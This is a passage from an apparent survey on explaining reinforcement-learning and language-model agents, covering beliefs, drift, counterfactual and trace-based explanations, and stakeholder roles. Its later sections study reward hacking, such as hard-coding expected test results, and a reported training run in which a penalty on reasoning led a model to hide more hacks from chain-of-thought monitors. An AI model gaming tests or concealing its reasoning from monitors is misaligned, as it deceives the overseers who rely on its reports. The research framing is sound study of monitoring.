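Such a summary can also mislead when the possibilities are far apart. Gupta and colleagues point out that one broad cluster of possibilities and two separate clusters can have much the same mean and spread. If chairs are equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, their average position is the middle, where there are none. In experiments with *particle filters*, which represent a belief as a set of weighted guesses, they found that a compressed belief is not necessarily a good basis for choosing actions,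 even if the original can be accurately reconstructed from it.

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether ordinary recurrent networks develop beliefs without any instruction to do so. They used environments with known rules, where they could calculate or approximate the correct belief b and compare it with the memory vector h by *mutual information*:

I(h; b) = E[ log₂ ( p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)) ) ]

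The result, in bits, measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated, and one bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities.

One environment was a T-shaped maze with a corridor of length 50, where the agent had to remember a signal at the start showing whether the treasure was up or down at the far end. The belief contains at most 6.67 bits of information, and the best networks captured about 6.5. Networks with more information about the belief generally achieved higher returns, and none with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum. The pattern was similar when 30% of moves went in a random direction, and on a simulated mountain where the agent could sense only its altitude.

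A network can reach a high total and still lack the information it needs to choose the right direction. The maze has 102 relevant states, 51 positions for each of the two treasure locations. A network whose memory always encoded its position but retained nothing about the treasure's location would reach log₂ 51 ≈ 5.67 bits, well above the 5-bit minimum, and would choose the wrong direction half the time. Explaining the turn therefore requires a separate test of whether the memory encodes the treasure's location.

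In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues separated useful from useless information by adding hidden variables that had no effect on the best action. The memory's information about these variables decreased during training. A trained memory thus seems to keep the parts of the belief that the task requires. A delivery robot might remember the noise well enough to choose a corridor but retain nothing about which room it came from, so it could not answer a question about the room. The memory also contained less information about the belief when the agent acted more randomly than usual, so a readout may be less reliable in the unusual situations that people ask about.

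Mutual information cannot show whether the network uses the belief. One test compares different histories that lead to the same belief, since an agent that acts on its belief should act the same way after each. Chattopadhayay and Halder use this as a formal requirement. A second test edits the memory, as researchers did with the Sokoban plans. If the robot acts on its belief, lowering its decoded belief in a blockage from 0.43 to 0.11 should make it turn into the short corridor.

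Sin and colleagues checked the link between belief and action in agents that list the answers still possible before each step. Untrained models' actions often didn't match their lists. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, the models committed to one of them on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and task. Training with a reward based on the exact posterior reduced this to 0.1% to 2.2%, although the reward did not depend on the list. But the lists did not become consistently more accurate. For example, if a trained agent lists only cup 4, a user can expect it to answer "cup 4", but the evidence may still allow cup 2.

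## Changing environments and changing policies

All the delivery robot's belief calculations started from a 20% chance that chairs block the short corridor. That figure describes one building at one time. If a new department moves in and stacks its furniture there, the robot needs a new figure, and so does anyone who has been using the old one to explain its behaviour.

Researchers call an environment *non-stationary* when its rules, its rewards or the other agents in it change over time. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed agents should keep learning, lists seasons, ageing hardware, market shifts and new regulations among the causes. An agent can also cause the change itself. For example, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like.

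Evidence about explanations under such changes is limited. The AAAI overview by Baier and colleagues lists two of the main problems as open questions: changes of plan or policy, and events that the system's model did not capture. Most of the experiments below kept the policy fixed, and several had no human participants.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | The delivery robot | What becomes of an old explanation |
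|---|---|---|
| The environment, while the policy stays fixed | Blockages become more common, but the robot keeps taking the short corridor | It still describes the choice but may no longer justify it |
| The policy | Engineers retrain the robot, or it keeps learning, and it switches corridors | It describes a policy that nobody runs any more |
| Other agents | A second robot learns to use the short corridor and gets in the way | It leaves out the second robot's response |
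| The user's mental model goes out of date | The robot switched last month, but an office worker still expects it in the short corridor | It fits the robot the worker remembers |

To the first robot, a second robot that learns looks like a change in the transition probabilities, but this change depends on what the first robot does. If both robots move to the long corridor, the short one becomes clear again, so no single blockage rate can explain the choice for long. Any of the other changes can also make a user's mental model out of date if nobody tells the user about them. A planned policy change can have the same effect, as with a Minecraft teammate whose policy changes from one phase of the task to the next.

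*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. In *virtual drift*, the agent encounters new observations, but the best action in familiar situations stays the same. In *real drift*, the same observation calls for a different action. For example, suppose a robot earns points for touching a certain object. Adding an unfamiliar object that it should leave alone causes virtual drift, while punishing it for touching the original object causes real drift. Virtual drift leaves an old explanation incomplete, but real drift can make it wrong about situations it used to cover.

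### From 20% to 30%

Suppose blockages rise from 20% to 30% of runs. The value of the short corridor then falls from 4.4 to 3.6, below the long corridor's 4.0, so the long corridor becomes the right choice. This is real drift, because the right choice has changed even though the junction looks the same.

"The short corridor is usually clear" is still true, since it is clear on 70% of runs, but it no longer explains what the robot should do. "Take the short corridor while the blockage rate is below 25%" also still holds, and it explains the switch. When the blockage rate was 20%, an office worker would have found both explanations satisfactory and probably preferred the simpler one.

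The threshold depends on other facts about the building, such as the length of the long corridor. If that corridor takes L steps, the short one is better when the blockage rate is below (L − 4)/8. The threshold is 25% for six steps, but falls to 12.5% if someone opens a door that shortens the long route to five. A conditional explanation can therefore become wrong when a quantity it leaves out changes, even though it stays correct when the quantity it mentions changes.

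Whether the robot switches depends on how it learns. With a fixed policy, it stays in the short corridor and loses 0.4 per run on average. A robot that averages over all its past runs reacts slowly. After 400 runs with a 20% blockage rate, it typically needs another 400 at 30% before its estimate reaches 25%. Until then, "it estimates the blockage rate at less than 25%" faithfully explains a bad decision. After the switch, the robot no longer visits the short corridor, so unless it sometimes explores, it will not find out if somebody moves the chairs.

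### Does an explanation carry over to new states?

There is a general argument for distrusting old explanations after a change:

1. People build and check an explanation using states that the policy visited in the past.
2. After the change, the policy visits states it did not visit before.
3. Agreement between explanation and policy in the old states sets no limit on their disagreement in the new ones.

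If all three premises hold, the explanation carries no guarantee for the new states.

The first premise applies to most distilled trees and extracted rules, but not to a decision tree that controls the robot directly, because that tree is the policy. However, at a blockage rate of 30%, an unchanged policy makes a wrong turn even if its description is perfect.

The second premise depends on the change. More frequent blockages send the robot into the same states in different proportions, and in that case the old tests still tell engineers something. Let p(s) be the share of time that the policy spent in state s before the change, q(s) the share afterwards, and c the largest value of q(s)/p(s). If a copy had fidelity F before the change, and neither the copy nor the policy has changed since, its new fidelity F′ satisfies:

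F′ ≥ 1 − c(1 − F)

If the fidelity was 0.94 and no state becomes more than 1.5 times as common as before, the new fidelity is at least 0.91. If the policy starts visiting a state it never visited before, p(s) is zero for that state, so no finite c exists and the formula doesn't limit how far fidelity can fall.

The third premise is correct about guarantees, but an explanation without one may still be a good guide. The rules that Veronese and colleagues extracted for picking up shelves also worked well in larger warehouses. But the saliency maps of Breakout agents changed when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks, which most people would consider a trivial change. How far an explanation carries over therefore needs testing for each policy and each kind of change.

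### Recordings from unfamiliar places

One way to run such a test is to take the agent somewhere unfamiliar and watch. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, turned this into a method of explanation:

1. Run the trained policy and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a second, exploratory policy steer the agent for a fixed number of steps to a place it rarely visits.
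3. Return control to the original policy.
4. Show people recordings of what it does from there.

The exploratory policy uses only moves that the environment allows. Placing the agent directly in random states would be simpler, but many of those states might be unreachable.

Frost and colleagues expected the recordings to help if the agent later started in a different but reachable place, if a wall disappeared without affecting how the agent represented the rest of its surroundings, or if the effects of actions changed in only a few places. They did not expect much help if the agent started somewhere it could never have reached in training, or if actions had different effects everywhere. They tested only the change of starting place.

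The agent had learned to reach a goal in a small world of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. Online participants watched ten recordings and then answered ten questions about the agent starting from other positions. In one task they chose its actual behaviour from three videos, and in the other they predicted whether it would succeed.

| Recordings shown | Chose the right behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
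|---|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual start | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Runs with critical states, from the usual start | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Guessing would have scored 33.3% in the first task, so people who saw the counterfactual trajectories did barely better than chance. The differences in the second task were not statistically significant. The low scores in the other two groups are more informative. Those participants had mostly watched the agent succeed, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded in the new room, so the recordings from the old conditions seem to have misled them. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

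The first task had ten people per group, so this is weak evidence for the method. The researchers also wrote the exploratory policy by hand to cover the rooms evenly, which would be much harder in a real building.

### Changing the model until the agent does what people expect

A user with an outdated mental model has a fairly definite expectation that an explanation can start from. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls its version of this problem Reinforcement Learning Policy Explanation (RLPE). An *actor* follows its policy, an *observer* expects different behavior, and an *explainer* looks for a change to the environment model that would make the actor behave as the observer expects.

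In their example, a taxi drives away from its waiting passenger. The explainer first removes the walls from the model and retrains the taxi. The taxi still drives away, so the walls are not the reason. The explainer then removes the need for fuel, and the retrained taxi heads straight for the passenger. This suggests that the original taxi drove away to refuel, which the observer probably did not know it had to do.

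Formally, the explainer has an MDP M, the expected policy π̃, which may cover only some states, and a set of possible changes, or *transforms*. It looks for a sequence of transforms τ that solves:

minimise d(M, τ(M)), subject to π_τ(M) agreeing with π̃ wherever π̃ is defined

Here τ(M) is the altered model, π_τ(M) is the policy the actor learns in it, and d measures how much the model has changed. Finkelstein and colleagues counted the individual changes, so an explanation with one change is better than one with two.

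The search takes a lot of computation because the explainer has to retrain the actor for each candidate. In tests on 12 environments, the fastest version reused earlier training and tried transforms in groups. In the single-agent environments, it achieved at least 84% agreement with the expected behaviour, and in one of them the exhaustive search took more than seven times as long. The observers were simulated, and a planning program with an incomplete model of the environment supplied their expectations. The results therefore show that the search works, but they don't show whether its explanations help people.

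RLPE suits the office worker who still expects the delivery robot to take the short corridor. If the explainer lowers the blockage rate from 30% to its earlier 20%, the robot takes the short corridor again, so the worker's information is probably out of date. Removing blockages altogether has the same effect, but wrongly suggests that the worker has never heard of the chairs. Counting the changes cannot distinguish these diagnoses, because each requires only one. A distance that also measured the size of the change would favour the correct diagnosis, which changes the rate by 10 percentage points rather than 30.

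*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) shows people how the environment would have had to differ for the agent to take another path. Users cannot retrain a policy, but they may be able to change the environment. For example, if a robot avoids a short corridor because of chairs, an office worker can move them. Explaining an agent can therefore lead people to change its environment.

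### Systems that adapt while they run

Software engineers call a system *self-adaptive* if it changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library, EARL, and tests it on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. In the simulation, an agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations. Its input consists of 38 features, including bike counts, weather and type of day, and its reward falls by 100 for each missing bike and by 0.01 for each bike moved. The agent learned to move bikes from two stations with many returns to two that often ran short.

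EARL explains a decision by looking for a counterfactual state, in which the agent would have acted differently. One of its four methods, GANterfactual-RL, generates such a state with a neural network. The other three, the RACCER methods, search for a state that the system could reach, either from the present or by changing earlier actions. Gajcin and colleagues applied all four methods to 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

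| Method | Time per explanation | Share of features changed | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond, after more than half a day of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as possible if, for instance, no station held more bikes than its capacity. Even the method that changed the fewest features changed about 12 of the 38, which is a lot for a person to compare. The study did not include users.

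Gajcin and colleagues also did not test drift. The agent responds to changing demand because it observes demand, but its policy stayed fixed while they explained it. If a new office block reversed the flow of bikes, the same methods could still show when the old policy would have acted differently, but not that it needed retraining.

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) deals with systems that continue to learn in operation. Its tool, XRL-DINE, breaks down each decision by source of reward and flags moments when the agent's choice seems uncertain, so that developers don't have to inspect every decision. Each explanation describes the policy as it is at that moment, so a developer who wants to know why the system decided differently last week still has to compare last week's explanation with the current one.

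### Comparing two versions of a policy

Most explanation methods cover a single model, as *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out, although people who work with a changing system have to compare versions. The simplest comparison reports only what is new. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines an explanation relative to a policy that the user already knows. For an update, it would be:

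e(s) = "as before" if π_new(s) = π_old(s), and π_new(s) otherwise

For the delivery robot, this could be a single line: "At the junction, it now takes the long corridor." The line is short because it relies on what the user already knows. A new employee would learn little from it, and an employee who had misunderstood the old policy would keep the misunderstanding.

Large policies may differ in thousands of states, so someone has to choose which differences to show. The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm in *I Don't Think So* lets one policy control the agent and asks the other what it would do in each state. When they disagree, the program lets each continue separately for a few steps and compares where they end up:

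I(s) = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

The states s₁ and s₂ are the two end points, and V is the sum of both policies' estimates of a state's value, after rescaling to make them comparable. The summary shows the disagreements with the largest differences, side by side.

In the first of two user studies, 74 people judged which of two agents was better at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. One pair was almost two versions of the same policy. Both agents had the same rewards, but one had trained for 1,000 episodes and scored about 50,000 on average, while the other had trained for 2,000 and scored about 110,000. For all three pairs in the study, people who saw the disagreements between the agents picked the better one significantly more often than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. A clip of the best agent hopping between logs apparently made it look indecisive to the HIGHLIGHTS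 group.

The second study asked 45 people what different simulated cars prioritized most, such as speed or keeping their distance. Disagreements gave a significant advantage in only one comparison, and that advantage arose mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. The method therefore seems better at showing which policy is superior than how the policies' priorities differ.

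The importance score has another weakness after the environment changes, because half of it comes from the old policy's estimates, which predate the change. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also compares where two policies are after a fixed number of steps, and the result depends on that number. After four steps, the old delivery policy has usually reached the office while the new one is still in the long corridor, so the update looks like a mistake. After twelve, both have arrived, and they differ only in the time they took.

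*Assessing Policy Updates* studies changing policies most directly. It tests whether contrasting recordings of an agent from before and after an update help people judge if the agent has improved.

Other methods track how a policy changes during training. Veronese and colleagues measure the syntactic and semantic distances between the logical rules they extract at different stages or from different agents. These distances can reveal a change of strategy that leaves the return unchanged, and can show whether agents that learn together are converging. But their final rules accounted for only about 30% of the warehouse robots' actions, so two versions of a policy could differ greatly in ways the rules do not capture.

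*REVEAL-IT* (2024) instead diagrams the largest changes in the network's weights, with thicker lines for larger updates. A developer can see which parts of the network changed and which parts several subtasks share, but not what the agent will now do differently. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) builds readable behaviour modes into a policy that learns new tasks over time. In principle, users could learn the modes once and then hear only when the robot uses them differently, provided each mode keeps its meaning as the robot learns.

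### Saying why the reasons changed

Suppose that on Monday the robot's display lists the short corridor as quicker on average, and on Friday it lists the long one. Both explanations may be faithful, but they appear to contradict each other. A working group in the seminar report by Baier and colleagues proposed a standard of *consistency* for such cases. If an agent's reasons have changed, it should explain why its new explanation differs from the old one.

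For the delivery robot, a sufficient answer would be that blockages have risen from 20% to 30% and the long corridor is better above 25%. To give this answer, the system has to store its earlier estimate along with the current one. The robot will also switch corridors at an unchanged blockage rate of 20% if a designer has added the penalty of 3 for late deliveries, and an explanation about chairs would then be false.

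RLPE could help find why the behaviour changed if the explainer used the old policy as the expected one. RLPE would then look for the smallest change to the current model that restores the old behaviour, such as lowering the blockage rate or removing the penalty. Finkelstein and colleagues did not test this use.

Sometimes a policy changes even though nothing relevant in the environment has. A robot that estimates the blockage rate from its last 50 trips through the short corridor will put it above 25% about 19% of the time, even if the true rate is still 20%. Retraining can also switch a robot between two equally good routes. In such cases the accurate explanation is chance. Users may not like that explanation, but it stops them from looking for a physical cause, such as moved chairs, that doesn't exist.

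Systems could also offer an explanation unprompted whenever they behave differently than before. Another seminar group doubted that this would work often. An agent in a small environment has usually settled on a fixed policy, so its behaviour rarely changes. In a large environment, an agent seldom returns to the same state, so there is little past behaviour to compare against.

### Events outside the model

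The delivery robot's model contains only clear corridors and corridors blocked by chairs. It therefore accounts for the blockage, even if the office worker is surprised by it, but it doesn't account for a locked fire door. At first the robot will treat the locked door as another stack of chairs, and an explanation drawn from its model will give a clear but wrong prediction that the robot will get through by step 12.

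The seminar group suggested watching for large differences in value between one state and the next, as a sign that something unlikely has happened. In the corridor, this would give too many alarms, because the robot meets chairs on one run in five, and each time its expected return drops from 4.4 to −2. This method may also miss the event that matters, the locked door, because it initially causes the same drop.

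A better sign is an observation that the model rules out. At step 13 the robot is still in the corridor, which has probability zero under both possibilities. The divisor N in the belief update is then zero, so the result is undefined. A system can detect this and report that the run has taken longer than its model allows, but it cannot identify the locked door as the cause because the model contains no doors.

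The seminar participants were interested in using language models to explain such unmodelled side effects. A language model with access to the camera image might well suggest that the door is locked, and an office worker could check. The suggestion would explain what happened in the corridor, but not why the robot spent 12 steps trying to get past a nonexistent stack of chairs.

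## Agents that give their reasons in words

A language model that uses images from the robot's camera and suggests a locked door as the explanation is describing a machine it does not control. Researchers built systems like this before today's language models existed, and called the technique *rationale generation*. Starting in 2017, Upol Ehsan and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played Frogger. They paired each remark with the state of the game and the player's move, and trained a translation network to turn a state and a move into a remark. When a reinforcement-learning agent played the game, the network generated remarks about the agent's moves as if a person had made them.

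The remarks sound sensible because people said similar things in similar positions. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this makes the remarks plausible but not necessarily faithful. Suppose one agent hops left because a lorry is coming, and another hops left only because moving to that square was rewarded in training. The network receives the same position and move from both, so it produces the same remark about the lorry. Ehsan and colleagues wanted remarks that people could follow in real time, and did not claim that the remarks revealed how the agent had decided.

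### Reasons computed from written rules

A program can also derive its sentences from the decision procedure. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, do this for a program that draws up a hospital's nursing roster under 20 rules, 18 of which are nurses' preferences. Ignoring a preference adds 3 penalty points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 plus the number of missing nurses. When someone asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the program supposes that she does not have it and looks for an undesirable consequence. If the night shift would then have two nurses instead of the required three, a penalty of 6 points, the program gives the understaffing as the reason.

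This reason reflects how the decision was made, because the same rules and penalties produced the roster. Some assignments may have no such reason. Howard, a nurse in the example, has no stated preferences, and swapping two of his shifts might not break any rules. The accurate answer would then be that another roster was just as good.

### Reading the trace of a language-model agent

Agents built on large language models leave a written record, though they have no list of penalties to consult. The model receives a task, writes out its reasoning (its *chain of thought*) and calls a tool, such as a web search or a booking system. The tool's output becomes part of the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer. The log of reasoning, tool calls and outputs is called an *execution trace*, and is in effect a trajectory that includes text.

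*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares this record with feature attribution as a way of explaining failures. It begins with a task that suits attribution, sorting job advertisements into IT and other work. Slight alterations to the inputs changed the ranking of influential features little for a logistic regression (a rank correlation of 0.86) and more for a neural network (0.61). These figures measure stability, and an unfaithful explanation can also be stable.

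They then examined language-model agents on two sets of tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent handles 50 customer requests by searching, rebooking and cancelling flights. In AssistantBench, an agent tries to answer 33 questions by browsing the web. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged violations of six behavioural standards. The table gives the airline results.

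| Standard | Failed runs with a violation | Successful runs with a violation | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions fit the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| Keeps track of the state consistently | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Calls tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |
| Chooses suitable tools | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Notices and recovers from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
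| Follows a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. For example, an agent might keep following a constraint that no longer applied until it made a final tool call that could not be undone. The success rate was 37.5% in runs where the agent lost track of the state and 73.5% in the other runs.

This result comes from a small sample. The percentages are consistent with 6 successes in 16 flagged runs and 25 in 34 unflagged ones. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, without correcting for the six standards tested. The counts also add up to 31 successes, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere. On AssistantBench, poor tool choice appeared only in failed runs, and Chaduvula and colleagues treat it as a decisive kind of mistake. But only two runs succeeded, and there would be about a 29% chance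 that neither was flagged even if tool choice were unrelated to success.

The attribution scores in the last column come from a logistic regression, not from the agent. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to six yes-or-no flags, trained the regression to predict success from the flags, and applied SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, to the regression. The scores rank the violations sensibly on the whole, but they do not show that incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs. They also cannot show when a booking went wrong, because the flags do not record timing, whereas GPT-5 had access to the whole trace.

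Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution cannot reliably diagnose such failures. Their experiment shows this for attribution applied to a summary of six flags, but they did not test it on the agent at every step. They suggest that step-by-step attribution could be informative alongside the tools the agent might have used, the contents of its memory and some method of joining the steps together. They also did not compare GPT-5's flags with a person's diagnosis of each failed run, so the evidence that the trace located the failures correctly is incomplete too.

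### From a trace to a report and a short narrative

A trace can run to hundreds of thousands of words, which few users will read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, published a method in September 2026 that condenses it in two stages, first into a structured report and then into a short narrative:

1. Convert the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations, keeping what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
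2. Split the user's request into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. At each step, let a language model propose which requirements the agent now treats as settled and what evidence it has for them. Each proposal must point to a particular place in the trace.
4. Discard proposals whose pointers are missing or of the wrong kind, using fixed rules.
5. Compare behaviour with evidence for every requirement, and record any mismatch.
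6. Let a language model put the finished report into words without adding anything to it.

The comparison in step 5 uses three yes-or-no values for each requirement. The first records whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. The second records whether the agent's own text contains evidence for it, and the third whether the output of its tools does. The eight possible combinations form a taxonomy of agent behaviour.

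| Agent treats it as settled | Evidence in its own text | Evidence from tools | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

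Suppose a user asks how many years passed between the opening of two bridges. The agent looks up the first date, never finds the second, and answers anyway. The label for the second date is then "ungrounded". If a search returns that date and the agent keeps looking for it, the label is "missed external evidence". If the agent writes down a date from memory and uses it, the label is "self grounded", which counts as a match between behaviour and evidence even when the date is wrong. A reader could easily take "grounded" to mean that an answer is correct, which Vineis and colleagues do not try to judge.

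They tested the method on 548 traces from three agents answering questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. They compared it with having the same language model fill in the structured report in one step or explain the raw trace directly. The staged method never failed, but direct explanation failed on 99 traces even after 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long for the model's input.

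Human annotators wrote reference reports for 32 of the traces. The staged reports recovered an average of 82% of the entries in these, and the reports written in one go recovered 6%. An entry with the right requirement but the wrong piece of evidence counted as an error, so the 6% mainly shows that a model cannot fill in this demanding form in a single attempt. The staged method did worse on one of the three agents, at 64%.

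The ratings of the narratives are more relevant to users. People judged 97% of the staged narratives satisfactory overall, compared with 31% of the direct explanations. They rejected 46% of the direct explanations as unfaithful to the trace. Across 26 traces and four criteria, they rated the staged narrative higher in 80 of 104 comparisons and lower in one.

A language model also rated the full set and preferred the staged narratives, but by smaller margins. Its ratings were more lenient than a person's. Of the 23 direct explanations that both rated, the model rated 83% satisfactory overall and the person 22%. The model did much better on faithfulness when it could consult the structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 narratives that people had judged unfaithful to the trace.

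"Faithful" has a narrower meaning in these results than in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. A narrative is faithful to the trace if it accurately relays what the agent did and wrote. If the agent wrote a false reason, a faithful narrative may repeat it. Vineis and colleagues reduce this risk by using the agent's next action, rather than its stated beliefs, to infer what it treats as settled. They also cite Ehsan and others, who warn in a 2026 paper that displaying a chain of thought can create an illusion of explainability.

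### Changing the supposed cause

Neither study of traces altered a supposed cause and ran the agent again, which is what a test of a stated reason requires. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and writes that it is taking the long corridor because it heard scraping. An engineer can restore the situation at the junction, delete the scraping from the log and let the model choose again. Since language models choose partly at random, she needs many replays of each version to estimate the effect:

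effect = P(long corridor | noise in the log) − P(long corridor | noise deleted)

If the robot takes the long corridor in 90 of 100 replays with the noise and in 15 of 100 without it, the effect is 0.75 and the noise clearly mattered. If the figures are 90 and 88, the robot would almost certainly have gone that way anyway.

Any disturbance might change the choice, so the engineer should also delete an irrelevant line of similar length, much as the Sokoban researchers added random patterns for comparison. A small effect can also mislead. If a second robot has reported chairs in the short corridor, either piece of evidence may be enough on its own, in which case deleting one will change nothing and she has to delete both.

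These replays can expose an invented reason, but they will not reveal a cause missing from the model's explanation, because the engineer has tested only the stated reason. To look for omissions, researchers can introduce a cause themselves. Suppose they add a hint towards a certain answer to 100 tasks, and the share of runs giving that answer rises from 20% to 70%. About 50 of the answers are then due to the hint. If the hint appears in the reasoning for only 15 runs, the reasoning discloses the hint's influence for at most 30% of those 50 answers.

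OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists reliance on a hint among the properties a reader might try to infer from an agent's reasoning. It also notes that success depends on the reader as well as the agent, since a better reader may notice more. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three types of test. Intervention tests change something in the input and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence. Process tests concern how the agent reached its answer, and outcome-property tests concern a feature of the result, such as whether code cheats.

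Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that such readings can work only if the mutual information between reasoning and output is above zero. A robot that writes "I am taking the best route" before every turn fails this condition, because the sentence is the same whichever corridor the robot takes. Meeting the condition is not sufficient, because the reader may still be unable to extract the information.

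The engineer can also test whether the model uses the reasoning it writes by changing "scraping" to "silence" in that reasoning and leaving the log unchanged. If the robot still takes the long corridor, the model may have based its choice on the log rather than on its written reasoning.

### A penalty on the reasoning itself

Even if a model's reasoning passes such tests today, further training can change it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its work on that model, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to written reasoning. Reward hacking is collecting reward by a shortcut that the designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent may write the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem.

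Such a penalty gives the model two ways to improve its score. It can stop taking shortcuts, or it can take them without writing anything that gives them away. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down by 61% |
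| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A reader of the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was hacking much less, when it was probably hacking more. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

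The 61% refers to vocabulary, not to the number of shortcuts the model disclosed. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to its frequency, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. Most hacks were still visible to someone who read the reasoning closely, but a program that counted suspicious words would have given badly misleading results.

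### How far to rely on written reasoning

Written reasoning has practical advantages over other ways of explaining long sequences of behaviour. Nobody has to choose reward sources, train probes or build a model of the environment. The agent writes the text anyway, an office worker can read it, and a few paragraphs may cover a search, a change of plan and a recovery from an error. The chain of thought can also be monitored for misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues report that this has proven effective in today's models, but they caution that it may be fragile under different training procedures, different data or continued scaling.

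The objection is that a language model learns from human writing, as the Frogger network learned from human remarks, so it can give a convincing reason regardless of what produced the action. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call and output that followed, and showing users where they differ. This catches an agent that writes "I will check the fare rules" and then books without checking, but not one that checks the rules and then chooses for another reason.

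Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model with such control could in principle keep a reason out of its text if training or instructions encouraged it to. Some reasoning may never become text. According to a news report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model was to use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step thinking.

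An admission in the reasoning is therefore much better evidence than silence. If an agent writes that it will copy the expected test results into its program, and the program contains them, there is little doubt that it hacked the tests. The strength of silence as evidence of honesty depends on how often agents hack without mentioning it. Suppose that 10% of an agent's solutions were hacks at the start of a run like Google's and 12.6% at the end, and that honest solutions never mention hacking. The share of hacks among solutions with innocent-looking reasoning would then rise from about 1.2% to 5%.

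## Roles and expertise: who needs which explanation

An engineer can check an agent's written reasons against its tool calls because she has the log, the time and the training to read it. Someone waiting for a parcel has none of these and mostly wants to know when the robot will arrive. According to Baier and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning group at the 2024 seminar wanted any taxonomy of explanations to cover who the users are and what they want from an explanation.

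### Five roles around one robot

A *stakeholder* is anyone with a reason to want an explanation. Around the delivery robot, most stakeholders have one of five roles.

| Role | Example | Typical question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The engineer who trains the policy | Is 4.4 the right value for the short corridor? | Action values, training runs, extracted rules |
| Operator | The supervisor of the building's robots | Is it stuck, and do I have to step in? | Its current state and its next few moves |
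| Teammate | The clerk who loads the parcels | When will it be back for the next one? | A short status message |
| Affected person | The recipient of a late parcel | Why was mine late, and can I prevent it next time? | The cause of this delay and what would remove it |
| Investigator | A safety officer after a collision | What did it detect, and what did it do then? | The recorded trajectory, the belief at each step, the version of the policy |

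People in these roles differ in how much time they have as well as in what they ask. The clerk has a second or two to glance at a display while lifting a box. The safety officer may have weeks, but needs records that exist only if the developers decided in advance to keep them. One person can also hold several roles, as when the engineer who trained the robot investigates the collision. Baier and colleagues add in their AAAI overview that technical users may want an explanation of the learning algorithm itself, which would not help the clerk.

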